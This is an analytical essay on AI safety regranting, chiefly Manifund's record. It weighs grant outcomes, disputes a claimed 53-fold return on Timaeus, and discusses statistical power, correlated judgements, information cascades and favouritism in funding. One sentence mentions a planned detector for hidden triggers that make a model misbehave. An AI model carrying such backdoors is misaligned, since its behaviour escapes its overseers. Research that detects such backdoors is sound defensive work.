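Long's grant has one of the clearest links to a result. According to his Manifund proposal, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, he would otherwise have spent the time on journalists, podcasts and applications for jobs and funding. In a belated update, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" and said he had used it to finish a paper with Ethan Perez of Anthropic on whether an AI system's statements about itself can help people judge its moral status. The paper is dated 2023, so it appeared within three months of the grant. The grant's link to Eleos AI is weaker, because Long had already published a report on AI consciousness and completed a philosophy fellowship, and might have founded the organisation anyway.

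ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, had been running on $35,000 a year, and Manifund was its first outside funder. The regrants totaled slightly more than a year's budget and let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. Richardson (2025), a member of Manifund's staff, reported in the review *What makes a good "regrant"?* that ChinaTalk's subscribers had risen from 26,000 to 51,000 since the first regrant. ChinaTalk also covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. A growing newsletter might have gained many of these readers without a grant. But Becker had said at the time that philanthropists avoided China for political reasons and lack of expertise, and that advertisers could be nervous too. If he was right, few others would have funded ChinaTalk, and this is the kind of gap that regrantors are supposed to fill.

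Neuronpedia began as a game about AI safety and later became a set of free tools for looking inside neural networks. The $2,500 was its first funding, and later funders included the LTFF and SFF. Bloom had been researching on his own for six months, and his grant paid for six more. He used them to release SAE Lens, an interpretability software library, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Within 18 months, people from three of the funded groups (Bloom's organisation, Timaeus and Apollo) had worked with researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of interpretability research. This is good evidence that the regrantors picked capable people, but not that those people needed the grants. In August 2025, Neel Nanda gave about $7,000 more towards SAE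 Lens and related projects.

It is harder to tell what the other two grants added. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the WMDP benchmark among CAIS's publications for March 2024, two months after his regrant. Manifund describes the benchmark as the work of a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used the money to pay expert consultants. The students may have needed the money, but CAIS had its own donors and other ways to pay for the work.

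Apollo had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and Manifund admits that this makes the grant less exciting than some others. Apollo has kept attracting funders, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. Manifund estimates that Apollo's company raised about $20 million in 2026, and treats this as roughly a tenfold return on the regrants.

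### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund makes a much larger claim for Timaeus. Timaeus's founders wanted to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training, which they call developmental interpretability. They asked for enough money to find out in six months whether the idea was worth pursuing. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Coefficient Giving then made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution.

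Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the 2023 regrants to Timaeus would be worth if they had bought shares in a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 that year. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million. Manifund had spent $5.2 million on regranting up to then, so it concludes that the Timaeus regrants alone would more than pay back the whole programme.

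Money raised can serve as a proxy for a company's value if investors buy the same share of the company each year, which Manifund states as an assumption. Even if this assumption holds, the result depends heavily on other choices that Manifund could reasonably have made differently. Each row of the table changes one of these choices and keeps the rest.

| Change | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
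|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | $7.6m |
| Timaeus gets credit for half of Resolution's grant | 133 | $19.1m |
| Timaeus gets credit for a tenth of it | 27 | $3.8m |
| Only the base part of the grant counts | 36 | $5.15m |
| Donors in each later year receive 20% of the shares | 27 | $3.9m |
| The multiple is divided by the field's growth since 2025 | 16 | $2.3m |

Manifund calls 20% conservative, and by headcount it is, since four of the seven founders Resolution names are from Timaeus. But the other three come from AISI and include its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who has led research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Resolution as a new organisation that Irving leads. If Coefficient funded Resolution mostly because of him, 20% is too high. The claim holds only if the figure is at least 14%.

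According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. If only the base grant is counted, the regrants fall just short of repaying the programme.

The next row in the table corrects for dilution. When a start-up raises money, new investors usually receive new shares, so earlier investors own a smaller percentage. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same percentage of itself each year but doesn't reduce the early donors' stake. If new donors had received 20% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, that stake would have shrunk to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of its original size.

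A similar organisation can raise far more now than it could have in 2023, and the last row adjusts for this. Funders expect to give about 3.3 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they did in 2025, and Coefficient says it has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million this calendar year. Part of the 53-fold rise therefore reflects increased funding across the field. Dividing by 3.3 is a crude adjustment because nobody knows how much of the money expected for 2026 will be spent. It also leaves out the growth between 2023 and 2025, which would lower the figure further.

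More fundamentally, no donor received $7.6 million. A start-up's investors can sell their shares, whereas Resolution's $160 million is money that Coefficient has agreed to spend. That money is a cost of trying to reduce the risks from AI, and is little evidence of whether anyone has reduced them. The multiple depends only on the sums of money involved, so it would still be 53 if all of Resolution's research bets failed, as Resolution warns they could, or if another team had raised the same money for a worthless idea.

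The calculation also gives no reason to prefer regrantors over other ways of choosing grants. It treats everyone who gave to Timaeus in 2023 as part of one funding round, so they would all have earned the same multiple. SFF, which chose Timaeus through the S-process, supplied $455,000, about three-quarters of that year's total, and by the same arithmetic its stake would be worth $24 million.

Supporters can answer that later funding is still a useful sign, because experienced grantmakers looked closely at Timaeus and chose to fund more of its work. That would be stronger evidence if the grantmakers had judged independently. Manifund recounts that Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, funded Timaeus first, and that Weinberg and Kidd added money because he had endorsed it. The regrantors' published reasons then helped when Timaeus applied to SFF. Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's former director,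 told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that this support had played a significant role in securing later grants. If so, the regrants had more influence than their size suggests, but the later grants are weaker confirmation that Hubinger was right, because the other funders may have partly relied on his opinion.

### Would someone else have paid?

Timaeus's founders said in their original Manifund proposal that they had no other funding yet, but had already sent similar, broader requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its other funding without the regrants. In the same review, Austin Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought both were obviously good and each regrantor hoped somebody else would pay. This counts against the idea that only a well-placed regrantor could have spotted them.

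The regrants' most plausible effect was an earlier start. Hoogland says the team began months sooner than it otherwise would have. If that means four months, it is about an eighth of the period between the first regrant and the merger. Manifund argues that even a short head start could be very valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. A donor who accepts that forecast may think $143,000 was a bargain for four months. But this is an argument for regranting as a faster way to fund projects that other funders would find anyway. Manifund's broader case is that regrantors find projects those funders would miss, and ChinaTalk is better evidence for that than Timaeus is.

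Manifund also chose its example after seeing the result. This matters less for a donor who expects a few large successes, because one outstanding grant can justify the cost of all the failures, and Manifund did compare the return with its whole budget. However, it seems to have chosen the measure afterwards as well, and any funder that can choose both the grant and the measure will find some success to report. When Richardson reviewed the same grant in 2025, he said that success meant finding out whether developmental interpretability was a viable line of research. A year later, with a record-breaking grant to point to, Manifund measured success in dollars raised.

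Richardson's earlier standard was better. Hoogland considered the first project a major success because experiments in several settings had confirmed the main predictions, although one planned analysis was unfinished when he wrote his final report. Richardson also thought the question had been answered favourably, but he called his own understanding of the research shallow. Although these judgements come from the grantee and the organisation that paid him, they are at least about the research.

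### Grants that went less well

The list of successes omits the second Manifund project by Timaeus, the programme's most celebrated grantee. Hoogland asked for $670,000 to pursue four lines of research and received $80,680 (12%), almost all of it in two donations of $50,000 and $30,000. In his final report, he said the team had not tried to complete all four because of the shortfall and changing priorities. They dropped one and never built the tool planned for another, a detector for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They left one study unpublished but used some of its ideas in a later paper that AISI funded. The fourth line led to a position paper and to research that continues. Larger funders kept Timaeus going after the second Manifund request fell short.

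Richardson also named three regrants that he thought fitted the programme badly. They came to $550,000, more than any of the six successes cost.

| Regrant | Regrantor | Richardson's concern |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to CAIS for a platform for writing on AI safety | Dan Hendrycks | He was funding his own organisation |
| $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Little public information, an already well-funded recipient and a risk of speeding up AI progress |
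| $100,000 to SaferAI for general support | Adam Gleave | Inexperienced leaders might expand too quickly |

Richardson described his views as low-confidence "hot takes", and Chen stressed that the grants were not necessarily bad. They mostly objected that other funders or direct donations could have covered the grants. Gleave disagreed about SaferAI. He said it was one of very few policy groups with any influence in the European Union and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

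Hendrycks also objected, since the platform, AI Frontiers, had been open for only two weeks. He suggested WMDP as a better example because it was similar but older. Manifund has judged the two grants inconsistently, since Hendrycks used both to fund work at the centre he directs, yet it counts WMDP as a top success and called AI Frontiers a poor fit. By 2026 it viewed AI Frontiers more favourably too, and its *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) mentions both grants in recommending him for another budget.

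Regrantors seldom express regret in public. One mild example concerns Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research. Richardson listed it among his three favourite regrants, but noted that Nanda, who had paid for most of the regrantors' share, was less sure it had been a particularly good grant. The 2024 survey got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous year's, and Leech didn't produce the polished version for policymakers. Manifund has since said that Chen's forum post about the survey led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest, but according to Richardson, the foundation gave $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000. The survey is not among the six successes Manifund listed in 2026.

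Neither of Manifund's reviews describes a project that collapsed or a recipient who returned the money, but some of the 331 grants to young projects must have achieved nothing. A student who gives up after three months has little reason to write a final report, and the regrantor has little reason to ask for one. Manifund also writes that it is happy with all its past regrantors, apart from a joking exception. This doesn't help a donor find out which of them chose badly.

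### What other programmes have published

The Future Fund collapsed before it published its planned review of regrants, and one of its grants shows how hard it would be to trace their results. According to Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?*, in about April 2022 the Future Fund gave $500,000 to a small charity whose purpose was to let traders on Manifold, a prediction market, donate their winnings. That charity became Manifund. By the logic of the Timaeus calculation, the Future Fund could claim part of the credit for every regrant Manifund has made since, although it was funding something quite different. The grant may also have been made by Future Fund staff rather than a regrantor, in which case regrantors could claim none of the credit.

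SFF publishes its recommendations in detail, but these cover what recommenders expected of a project, not how it turned out. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) comes closer to a review. In it, Zvi Mowshowitz assessed many of the organisations he had come across as an SFF recommender. He had struggled to find worthy applicants in his first round, in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and 2025. He was short of time and relied a good deal on rules of thumb. He also left out organisations that he considered a poor use of further donations, so readers can't tell which SFF grantees disappointed him.

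The LTFF is the closest comparison in size. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed the fund, reported that it paid out 327 grants worth $12.2 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Manifund's regrantors made almost the same number of grants in three years, but they chose them individually, while the LTFF used a committee. The payout report lists where the money went, but an evaluator would still have to find out what each recipient did with it. That would be difficult to do for the 52 recipients who asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.4 million.

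### Why a few hundred grants are too few

Suppose an evaluator did follow up both sets of grants and agreed on what counts as a hit. If the true hit rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number of grants needed in each group is

(1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The required number depends mostly on the gap between the two rates, because the formula divides by the square of that gap.

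| Hit rate of one method | Hit rate of the other | Grants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |

A few hundred grants would probably be enough to show that regrantors had tripled the hit rate. If they had only doubled it, which would still be impressive, a comparison with 330 grants in each group would detect the difference about two-thirds of the time.

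Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each grant is a separate test. According to Manifund, its 331 grants went to 201 projects. Five regrantors gave to Forethought in the 2025 cycle, and if Forethought succeeds, that is one hit, not five. With 201 projects in each group, the chance of detecting a doubled hit rate falls to slightly below half. The count also gives a $600 travel grant the same weight as $335,000 for Apollo, so one method could produce more hits per grant than another but fewer per dollar.

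The seven recipients in Manifund's list of successes make up 3.5% of the 201 projects. If they were the only successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, allowing for chance. There may be others, because Manifund picked its favourites and didn't apply a fixed standard to all 201. The first Timaeus regrant also took nearly three years to look like an outstanding success. At that pace, the 146 grants from the 2025 cycle, 44% of the total, can't be judged until 2028 or 2029.

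## Do many delegates fund a wider range of work?

Donors can already see how varied Manifund's recent grants are, although it is too early to judge their results. Grants can vary in topic, in the methods used within a topic, in where recipients work, and in whether recipients are newcomers or organisations that other funders already know. A programme can do well on one of these and badly on another, as it would if it funded ten interpretability teams in ten countries that all used the same technique.

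The kind of variety a donor should want depends on what she is unsure about. A donor convinced that interpretability matters most loses by funding other topics, but she may not know which technique will work. If two projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% if they are independent, but only 10% if they depend on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes is 0.2 either way, so varied methods help only if the first success is worth more than the second, as it usually is when both teams are trying to solve the same problem. A donor who thinks foundations overlook able people far from San Francisco and London should care more about variety in places and recipients, and might be happy to fund ten people with similar ideas.

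### Thirteen names, two opinions

The hope behind regranting is that thirteen people will see thirteen different parts of the field, but people with similar training and contacts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average opinion is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges.

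| Number of judges | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If regrantors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, Manifund's 13 regrantors count as fewer than two independent judges, and adding more at the same correlation would never bring the total above two. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 would raise the total more than recruiting 87 more people like them. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation among AI safety delegates, so the table shows only how much it could matter. The correlation covers only errors, so it is not a problem if two regrantors agree because they are both right.

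Regrantors don't average their opinions, so in their case the formula is mainly a guide to how strong the evidence from a list of backers is. The range of what they fund depends more on which projects they all miss. If each regrantor notices one in five of the projects worth funding, 13 regrantors with unrelated contacts would together notice almost 95% of them. If all 13 have the same contacts and notice the same projects, they would together notice only 20%.

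### Where the money went in Manifund's 2025 cycle

The 146 grants that Manifund lists for its 2025 cycle went to 88 projects, most of which had only one regrantor.

| Regrantors behind the project | Projects | Grants | Money | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63 | 68 | $0.70m | $11,000 |
| Two or more | 25 | 78 | $1.28m | $51,000 |

Projects with a single regrantor made up 72% of the total but received 35% of the money. The eight largest projects received $1.11 million, or 56%, and seven of them had two to five regrantors. In the next table, "established" means the organisation or project was already operating when the regrantors funded it.

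| Project | Total | Regrantors | Largest backer's share | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | 55% | Established |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | 100% | New |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | 37% | Established |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | 87% | Established |
| Film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 | 97% | New |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | 74% | Established |
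| Acausal research | $80,000 | 3 | 50% | New |
| Asterisk's AI blogging fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | 86% | New |

One way to summarise such a distribution is to square each project's share of the money, add up the squares and divide one by the result. For the whole cycle this gives about 16, so the money was as concentrated as if Manifund had split it equally among 16 projects instead of 88.

But the number of regrantors behind each project overstates how much they agreed. Gavin Leech gave $97,000 for the film and Austin Chen gave the other $3,000. Across all 25 co-funded projects, the largest backers supplied about $0.8 million of the $1.28 million. Across the whole cycle, about three-quarters of the money came from a project's only or largest backer. Much of the overlap also came from two people, Ryan Kidd and Chen. They made almost half of all the grants, many of them small, and one or both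 contributed to 23 of the 25 co-funded projects. Without them, only ten projects would have had more than one regrantor.

The projects covered a wide range of topics, but most of the money went to a narrow range of them. Judging by their titles, at least 14 projects had no obvious connection to AI. They included work on organ donation, the culling of male chicks in Asia and a drug that might reduce the need for sleep. Together they received about $61,000, or 3% of the money. Chen funded 11 of the 14, so this variety came more from one regrantor's broad interests than from the number of regrantors.

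The largest grant to a place far from the field's main centres also came from one person. Joel Becker provided all the money for Lyptus, an early-stage research group in Sydney. Other places received much less. For example, Kidd gave $5,000 for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference, and Chen gave $5,000 for a group in Germany.

Established recipients got 64% of the money that went to the eight largest projects and about 56% of the money that went to the top twenty, which took more than three-quarters of the cycle's total. The rest went to individuals, young groups and first-time projects. This division is rough, because an experienced organisation can start something new. For example, the blogging fellowship counts as new although an existing magazine runs it. Neel Nanda, its main backer, wrote that existing funders had overlooked it.

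Some grants to established groups did little to widen the field. Regrantors gave $25,000 to PIBBSS and $28,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, while SFF's 2025 round recommended about $1 million for PIBBSS and $783,000 for Tarbell. However, an established group may still be short of money. Two of Lightcone's four backers said it struggled to get money from the usual funders.

These figures don't show whether a committee with the same $2 million would have funded a narrower range. The LTFF's committee made hundreds of grants too, so a donor can support many small projects without many delegates. In a fair comparison, a committee and a group of regrantors would have equal budgets and access to the same applicants, and researchers would count how many of each group's recipients had no other funder.

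### When one grant leads to another

Each grant on Manifund's website is also an endorsement that other regrantors can see. Suppose half of all projects are good, and anyone who studies a project forms the right impression 70% of the time. The first two regrantors like a project and fund it. A third studies it and is unimpressed, but she reasons that two favourable impressions outweigh her one. She puts the chance that the project is good at 70% and funds it too. Everyone after her can reason the same way, whatever their own impression.

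Economists call this an *information cascade*. In the example, the first two regrantors each have a 30% chance of being wrongly impressed by a bad project, so both are wrongly impressed by 9% of bad projects, which starts a cascade in favour. If all 13 then contribute, their endorsements contain no more information than the first two. The later regrantors have acted sensibly, but nobody else learns their own impressions of the project.

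Hidden refusals make the problem worse. If ten people studied a project and only two liked it, the odds that it is bad are about 160 to one under the same assumptions. But on a website that shows grants and not refusals, the next regrantor sees only the two endorsements.

This may be part of what happened with Timaeus, where two regrantors followed Evan Hubinger's lead. Manifund argues that publishing grants and the reasons for them also helps other funders fill gaps and helps researchers decide what to work on. The effect of publication on the range of work funded therefore depends partly on whether readers treat a grant as a recommendation or as a reason to fund something else. Manifund also counts it as a benefit that the community learns which kinds of work are respected and funded. That helps applicants avoid hopeless proposals, but it may also encourage them to imitate work that regrantors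 recently funded.

Several regrantors can back the same project for independent reasons. Forethought's five backers all gave in February 2026, starting with Nanda, who had invited it to apply. This order would fit a cascade, but Ethan Perez, who gave $100,000, had his own reason to value Forethought's work. He wrote that it was among the biggest influences on his own safety research and had opened up areas he hadn't considered. Four regrantors each gave Transluce $10,000 in March 2026, which is harder to interpret. The equal sums suggest that they had agreed to split the funding, though each could still have judged the project separately beforehand.

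A project's only regrantor may also rely on other people's opinions. Becker described his view of Lyptus as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", and Thomas Larsen asked several people he trusted before he funded the acausal research. Asking experts is sensible, but if many regrantors consult the same ones, their errors will be correlated even when they never fund the same project. To tell a cascade from separate good judgements, Manifund would need to know what each regrantor thought before seeing anyone else's grant.

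### Should funders spread money more thinly?

Research on science funding gives some support to spreading money among more recipients. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which compared grant size with results. In 17 of these, larger grants were associated with worse results, made no clear difference, or brought smaller gains per dollar above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants did better but did not check whether the gains eventually diminished.

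The funding level at which returns diminished varied widely. At one of the US National Institutes of Health, laboratories published only modestly more once their funding passed about $250,000 to $300,000, and their output fell above about $750,000. At another, the gains diminished only with grants above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large.

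Most regrants are far below these thresholds, so the review gives no direct reason to make them smaller still. Its evidence comes mainly from North America and from biomedicine, and it measures success mostly by publications and citations. Ten of the 24 studies that measured performance relied on simple correlations. Large grants may look better than they are if capable scientists attract them, or worse if funders give them for work that is expensive and slow to publish.

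One argument for spreading money among more recipients is that it funds more attempts, which increases the chance that something unexpected works. An argument against is that some research needs a team, expensive equipment or enough money to plan ahead. A regrantor can give fifty people money for a conference, but none of them can train a large model with it. Both arguments concern the number of recipients, and a foundation with one decision-maker could spread its grants as widely as a hundred regrantors could.

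Aagaard and colleagues also warn in their review that separate funders can unintentionally concentrate money, especially if they use similar standards and don't know what the others have funded. Ten regrantors who each ask for a strong track record may all choose the same few groups while each believes she is adding variety. Sharing information about who has already received money would help, though in a cascade the same information leads people to copy one another.

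### Novel ideas and outsiders

Adding reviewers won't widen the range of funded work if they share a dislike of unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for this dislike at an American medical school that was inviting research ideas on diseases of the hormone system. They recruited 142 senior and junior researchers, about a third of whom had published on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The researchers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

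Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the 21 million articles of a medical database. The keywords were the standard ones that librarians attach to medical research. They estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the subject, the author's record and features of the proposal such as its references and figures. A little novelty raised the score, and the penalty applied mainly to the most novel fifth of proposals. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of panels that choose research and development projects, similarly argues that organisations favour intermediate levels of novelty.

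The novelty result is less certain than its size suggests. Without the adjustments, the gap was only about a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. The adjusted estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had the necessary details only for authors at the university. They assigned evaluators at random but could not randomize how novel a proposal was, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may be worse on average. A donor who wants unusual work has reason to take the penalty seriously, but some low scores for odd ideas may be deserved.

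The experiment gave firmer evidence about expertise because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. They gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research. The gap between the nearest and farthest proposals was about one point, and evaluators who had never published on the diseases gave scores 0.4 points higher on average. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone moved the average proposal about 32 places out of 150.

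A delegate from another field may therefore back projects that insiders would reject, though partly because she can't see their flaws. If her budget is fixed, her general leniency matters less than how she ranks the projects. To use insiders' knowledge without giving them a veto, the donor could let outsiders propose unusual projects and ask an insider to list the flaws, but leave the decision to the outsider.

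Some outsiders never apply. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing their 3,076 subfields with similar ones whose leaders had lived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%.

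Many of the new papers came from scientists in other fields. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. The prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have been enough to deter them. But the stars' surviving collaborators could still limit entry, particularly in close-knit fields and where they held positions that influenced grants or publication.

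The collaborators' role is the most relevant to a donor, because twenty delegates who all learned the subject from the same few people may discourage an outsider as effectively as one famous scientist. However, Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. AI safety is much younger and already draws many people from other subjects, so the effect there could be weaker. The study also measured new papers, not funding applications, and a grant might persuade outsiders to enter a field whose leaders are still active.

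### Choices that should widen the range

Recruiting delegates from different fields should help more than recruiting more from the same field. If 12 delegates come from one field and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.8 independent judges. If three come from each of four fields, with a correlation of 0.5 within each field and 0.1 between fields, they count as about 4.1. Manifund says it is especially keen to hear from potential self-funded regrantors whose networks are "currently undercovered". But it has noted that many of its 2025 regrantors began as its own grantees. They know what it is like to need a small grant, but they may also direct Manifund to people it already knows.

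Donors can make cascades less likely by asking delegates to write down their judgements before they see anyone else's. If 13 people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. Their errors won't be fully independent, but even partly independent judgements are more useful than 13 endorsements that mostly repeat two people's opinions. The delegates can publish these judgements, including refusals, before they argue and change their minds. Lightcone Commons would need to hide its staff's star ratings until recommenders had entered their own, although busy recommenders might then spend more time on weak applications.

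Reserving part of the budget for new recipients more directly addresses the tendency to fund established groups. For example, a donor could give each regrantor $100,000 and require that $30,000 go to people or organisations that no large funder has supported in the past two years. She would have to accept some weaker grants, since other funders may have had good reasons for saying no. She would also need to check that an established group hadn't just renamed a project. Reserving the whole budget would go too far. It would exclude neglected organisations that once had a large grant, and newcomers who do well would lose their funding just as they became ready to use more.

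Separate tracks can protect a topic that a general panel would neglect. SFF's Freedom Track was the only source of money for 17 projects in 2025, although the other tracks might have funded some of them otherwise. A track works only for topics the donor can name beforehand, and it won't produce independent opinions if its members know the same people. It may also force the donor to fund weak projects in a year with few good ones, unless the budget can move to another track.

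None of these choices helps if the same people keep applying. Manifund plans to look for recipients more actively, perhaps by paying scouts or building a database of everyone in AI safety and using language models to suggest who should apply. The database might include researchers whom no regrantor knows, but it would leave out people who haven't entered the field yet. To reach them, a donor would need some delegates who work in other subjects and can tell colleagues there that money is available.

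## Do personal networks capture the money?

Manifund wants its regrantors to fund people they know, and suggests that they ask friends and colleagues for leads. It wrote that it would be less excited about a grant from Evan Hubinger to MATS, where he mentors researchers, than about grants to the people he mentors, who have less money and are less visible. Grants to acquaintances are therefore mainly evidence that regrantors followed this advice. *Capture* is the worse problem of grants depending more on personal ties to regrantors than on the merit of the projects.

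A delegate may fund an acquaintance because she knows more about his work than about a stranger's. She may also do it because she likes him, owes him a favour or wants her own part of the field to grow. Outsiders can't tell these grants apart, although the donor benefits from the delegate's better information and loses money to favouritism.

### Telling knowledge from favouritism

Suppose 50 acquaintances and 50 strangers each ask a regrantor to fund a project, and ten projects in each group are good. She judges an acquaintance's project correctly 90% of the time and a stranger's 70% of the time.

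| Applicants | Number | Good projects among them | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances whose projects she likes | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Strangers whose projects she likes | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| Strangers whose projects she dislikes | 31 | 3 | 10% |
| Acquaintances whose projects she dislikes | 37 | 1 | 3% |

If she funds only projects with at least a 50% chance of being good, all 13 of her grants go to acquaintances, even though she applies the same standard to everyone. If she lowers the threshold to one in three, she also funds 19 strangers.

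Now suppose she also does favours for seven acquaintances whose projects she dislikes. About 46% of her 20 grants to acquaintances still go to good projects, compared with 37% of her grants to strangers. An evaluator who compared these averages would conclude she was right to prefer acquaintances, and would miss the favours. The favours show up only in the borderline cases, where the acquaintances who got them had a 3% chance of having a good project and the strangers she turned down had a 10% chance.

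An evaluator needs results for the people a delegate refused as well as those she funded, and a record, made before the decision, of who knew whom. Randomly assigning applications to delegates would also help. Similar applicants would then sometimes face a friend and sometimes a stranger, and the difference in their success rates would show how much friendship affected their chances. Manifund publishes grants but not refusals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has applications from people it turned down, but it tells applicants that it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant.

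Italy uses a lottery to assign evaluators to its academic promotion committees. *Top Researchers on Committees* (2026) reports that committees with better-published members choose candidates who later collect more citations and advance faster. Because of the lottery, this can't be explained by better candidates choosing better committees. This is good evidence that accomplished researchers are better judges of research, but it concerns the evaluators' publication records, not their friendships.

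### Reviewers who knew the work

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, looked for both knowledge and favouritism on NIH grant review committees. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. She then compared the committees' decisions with the citations that applicants' work later received.

Close reviewers were better informed. When one sat on the committee, an application's chance of funding rose more steeply with the citations its research later received, so the committee was better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Close reviewers were also biased in favour of work in their own area. But the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding them would lower the average quality of NIH-funded projects by about 3%.

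Applicants cited by many reviewers may be better scientists, which would explain their success without bias. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. An appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a version of the same study, shows that these applicants were of similar quality. Permanent members probably have more influence than temporary ones, so if applicants cited by more permanent members do better, the advantage comes from the committee rather than their research.

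A loss of 3% is small. The NIH gains a little by keeping close reviewers, but a funder with another reason to exclude them could do so without losing much. The measure may also overstate how well these reviewers judge quality, because many citations come from their own field, and they may be good at predicting what their colleagues will like.

Li's result is only a rough guide to regranting. Citing someone's paper is not the same as being their friend, and an NIH reviewer close to an applicant still had to persuade a committee. A regrantor decides alone, so her knowledge and her bias both fully affect the decision. Whether her knowledge outweighs her bias could vary between regrantors.

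In the medical-school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own research, which seems to contradict Li. But they didn't know who had written the proposals, and NIH reviewers did. People may be strict about ideas they understand well and lenient towards colleagues they respect. NIH reviewers may also have wanted more money for their own subfields, as Li suggests. If respect for colleagues is the main cause, hiding names would remove much of the bias, but a regrantor who starts from a conversation with the applicant can't do that.

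The 3% also leaves out people who never apply. Li told the American Economic Association that minority students and students from rural colleges may decide not to enter a field that looks "clubby". In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li adds that a researcher who expects bias against her field or institution may put less effort into her research and application. Her work would then really be weaker, so a later comparison would make the committee look fair.

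### What SFF rewarded in 2021

Zvi Mowshowitz described how personal ties affected his first SFF round, in 2021, when six recommenders allocated $9.6 million. He listed ten things that would get an applicant more money, though he did not want applicants to do them. One was to associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest.

He thought these ties helped in three ways. People who knew insiders were more likely to hear of SFF and to know how to present themselves. Recommenders who knew an applicant, or trusted someone who did, could save hours of research. And organisations with a credible link to effective altruism got the benefit of the doubt, because recommenders felt comfortable with them.

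Only the time saved on research clearly reflects better information. An insider who has heard of SFF has an advantage before anyone judges the project, and even a fair panel can't consider an outsider who didn't apply. Comfort is closest to favouritism, though a group's reputation can also be evidence of how its members behave.

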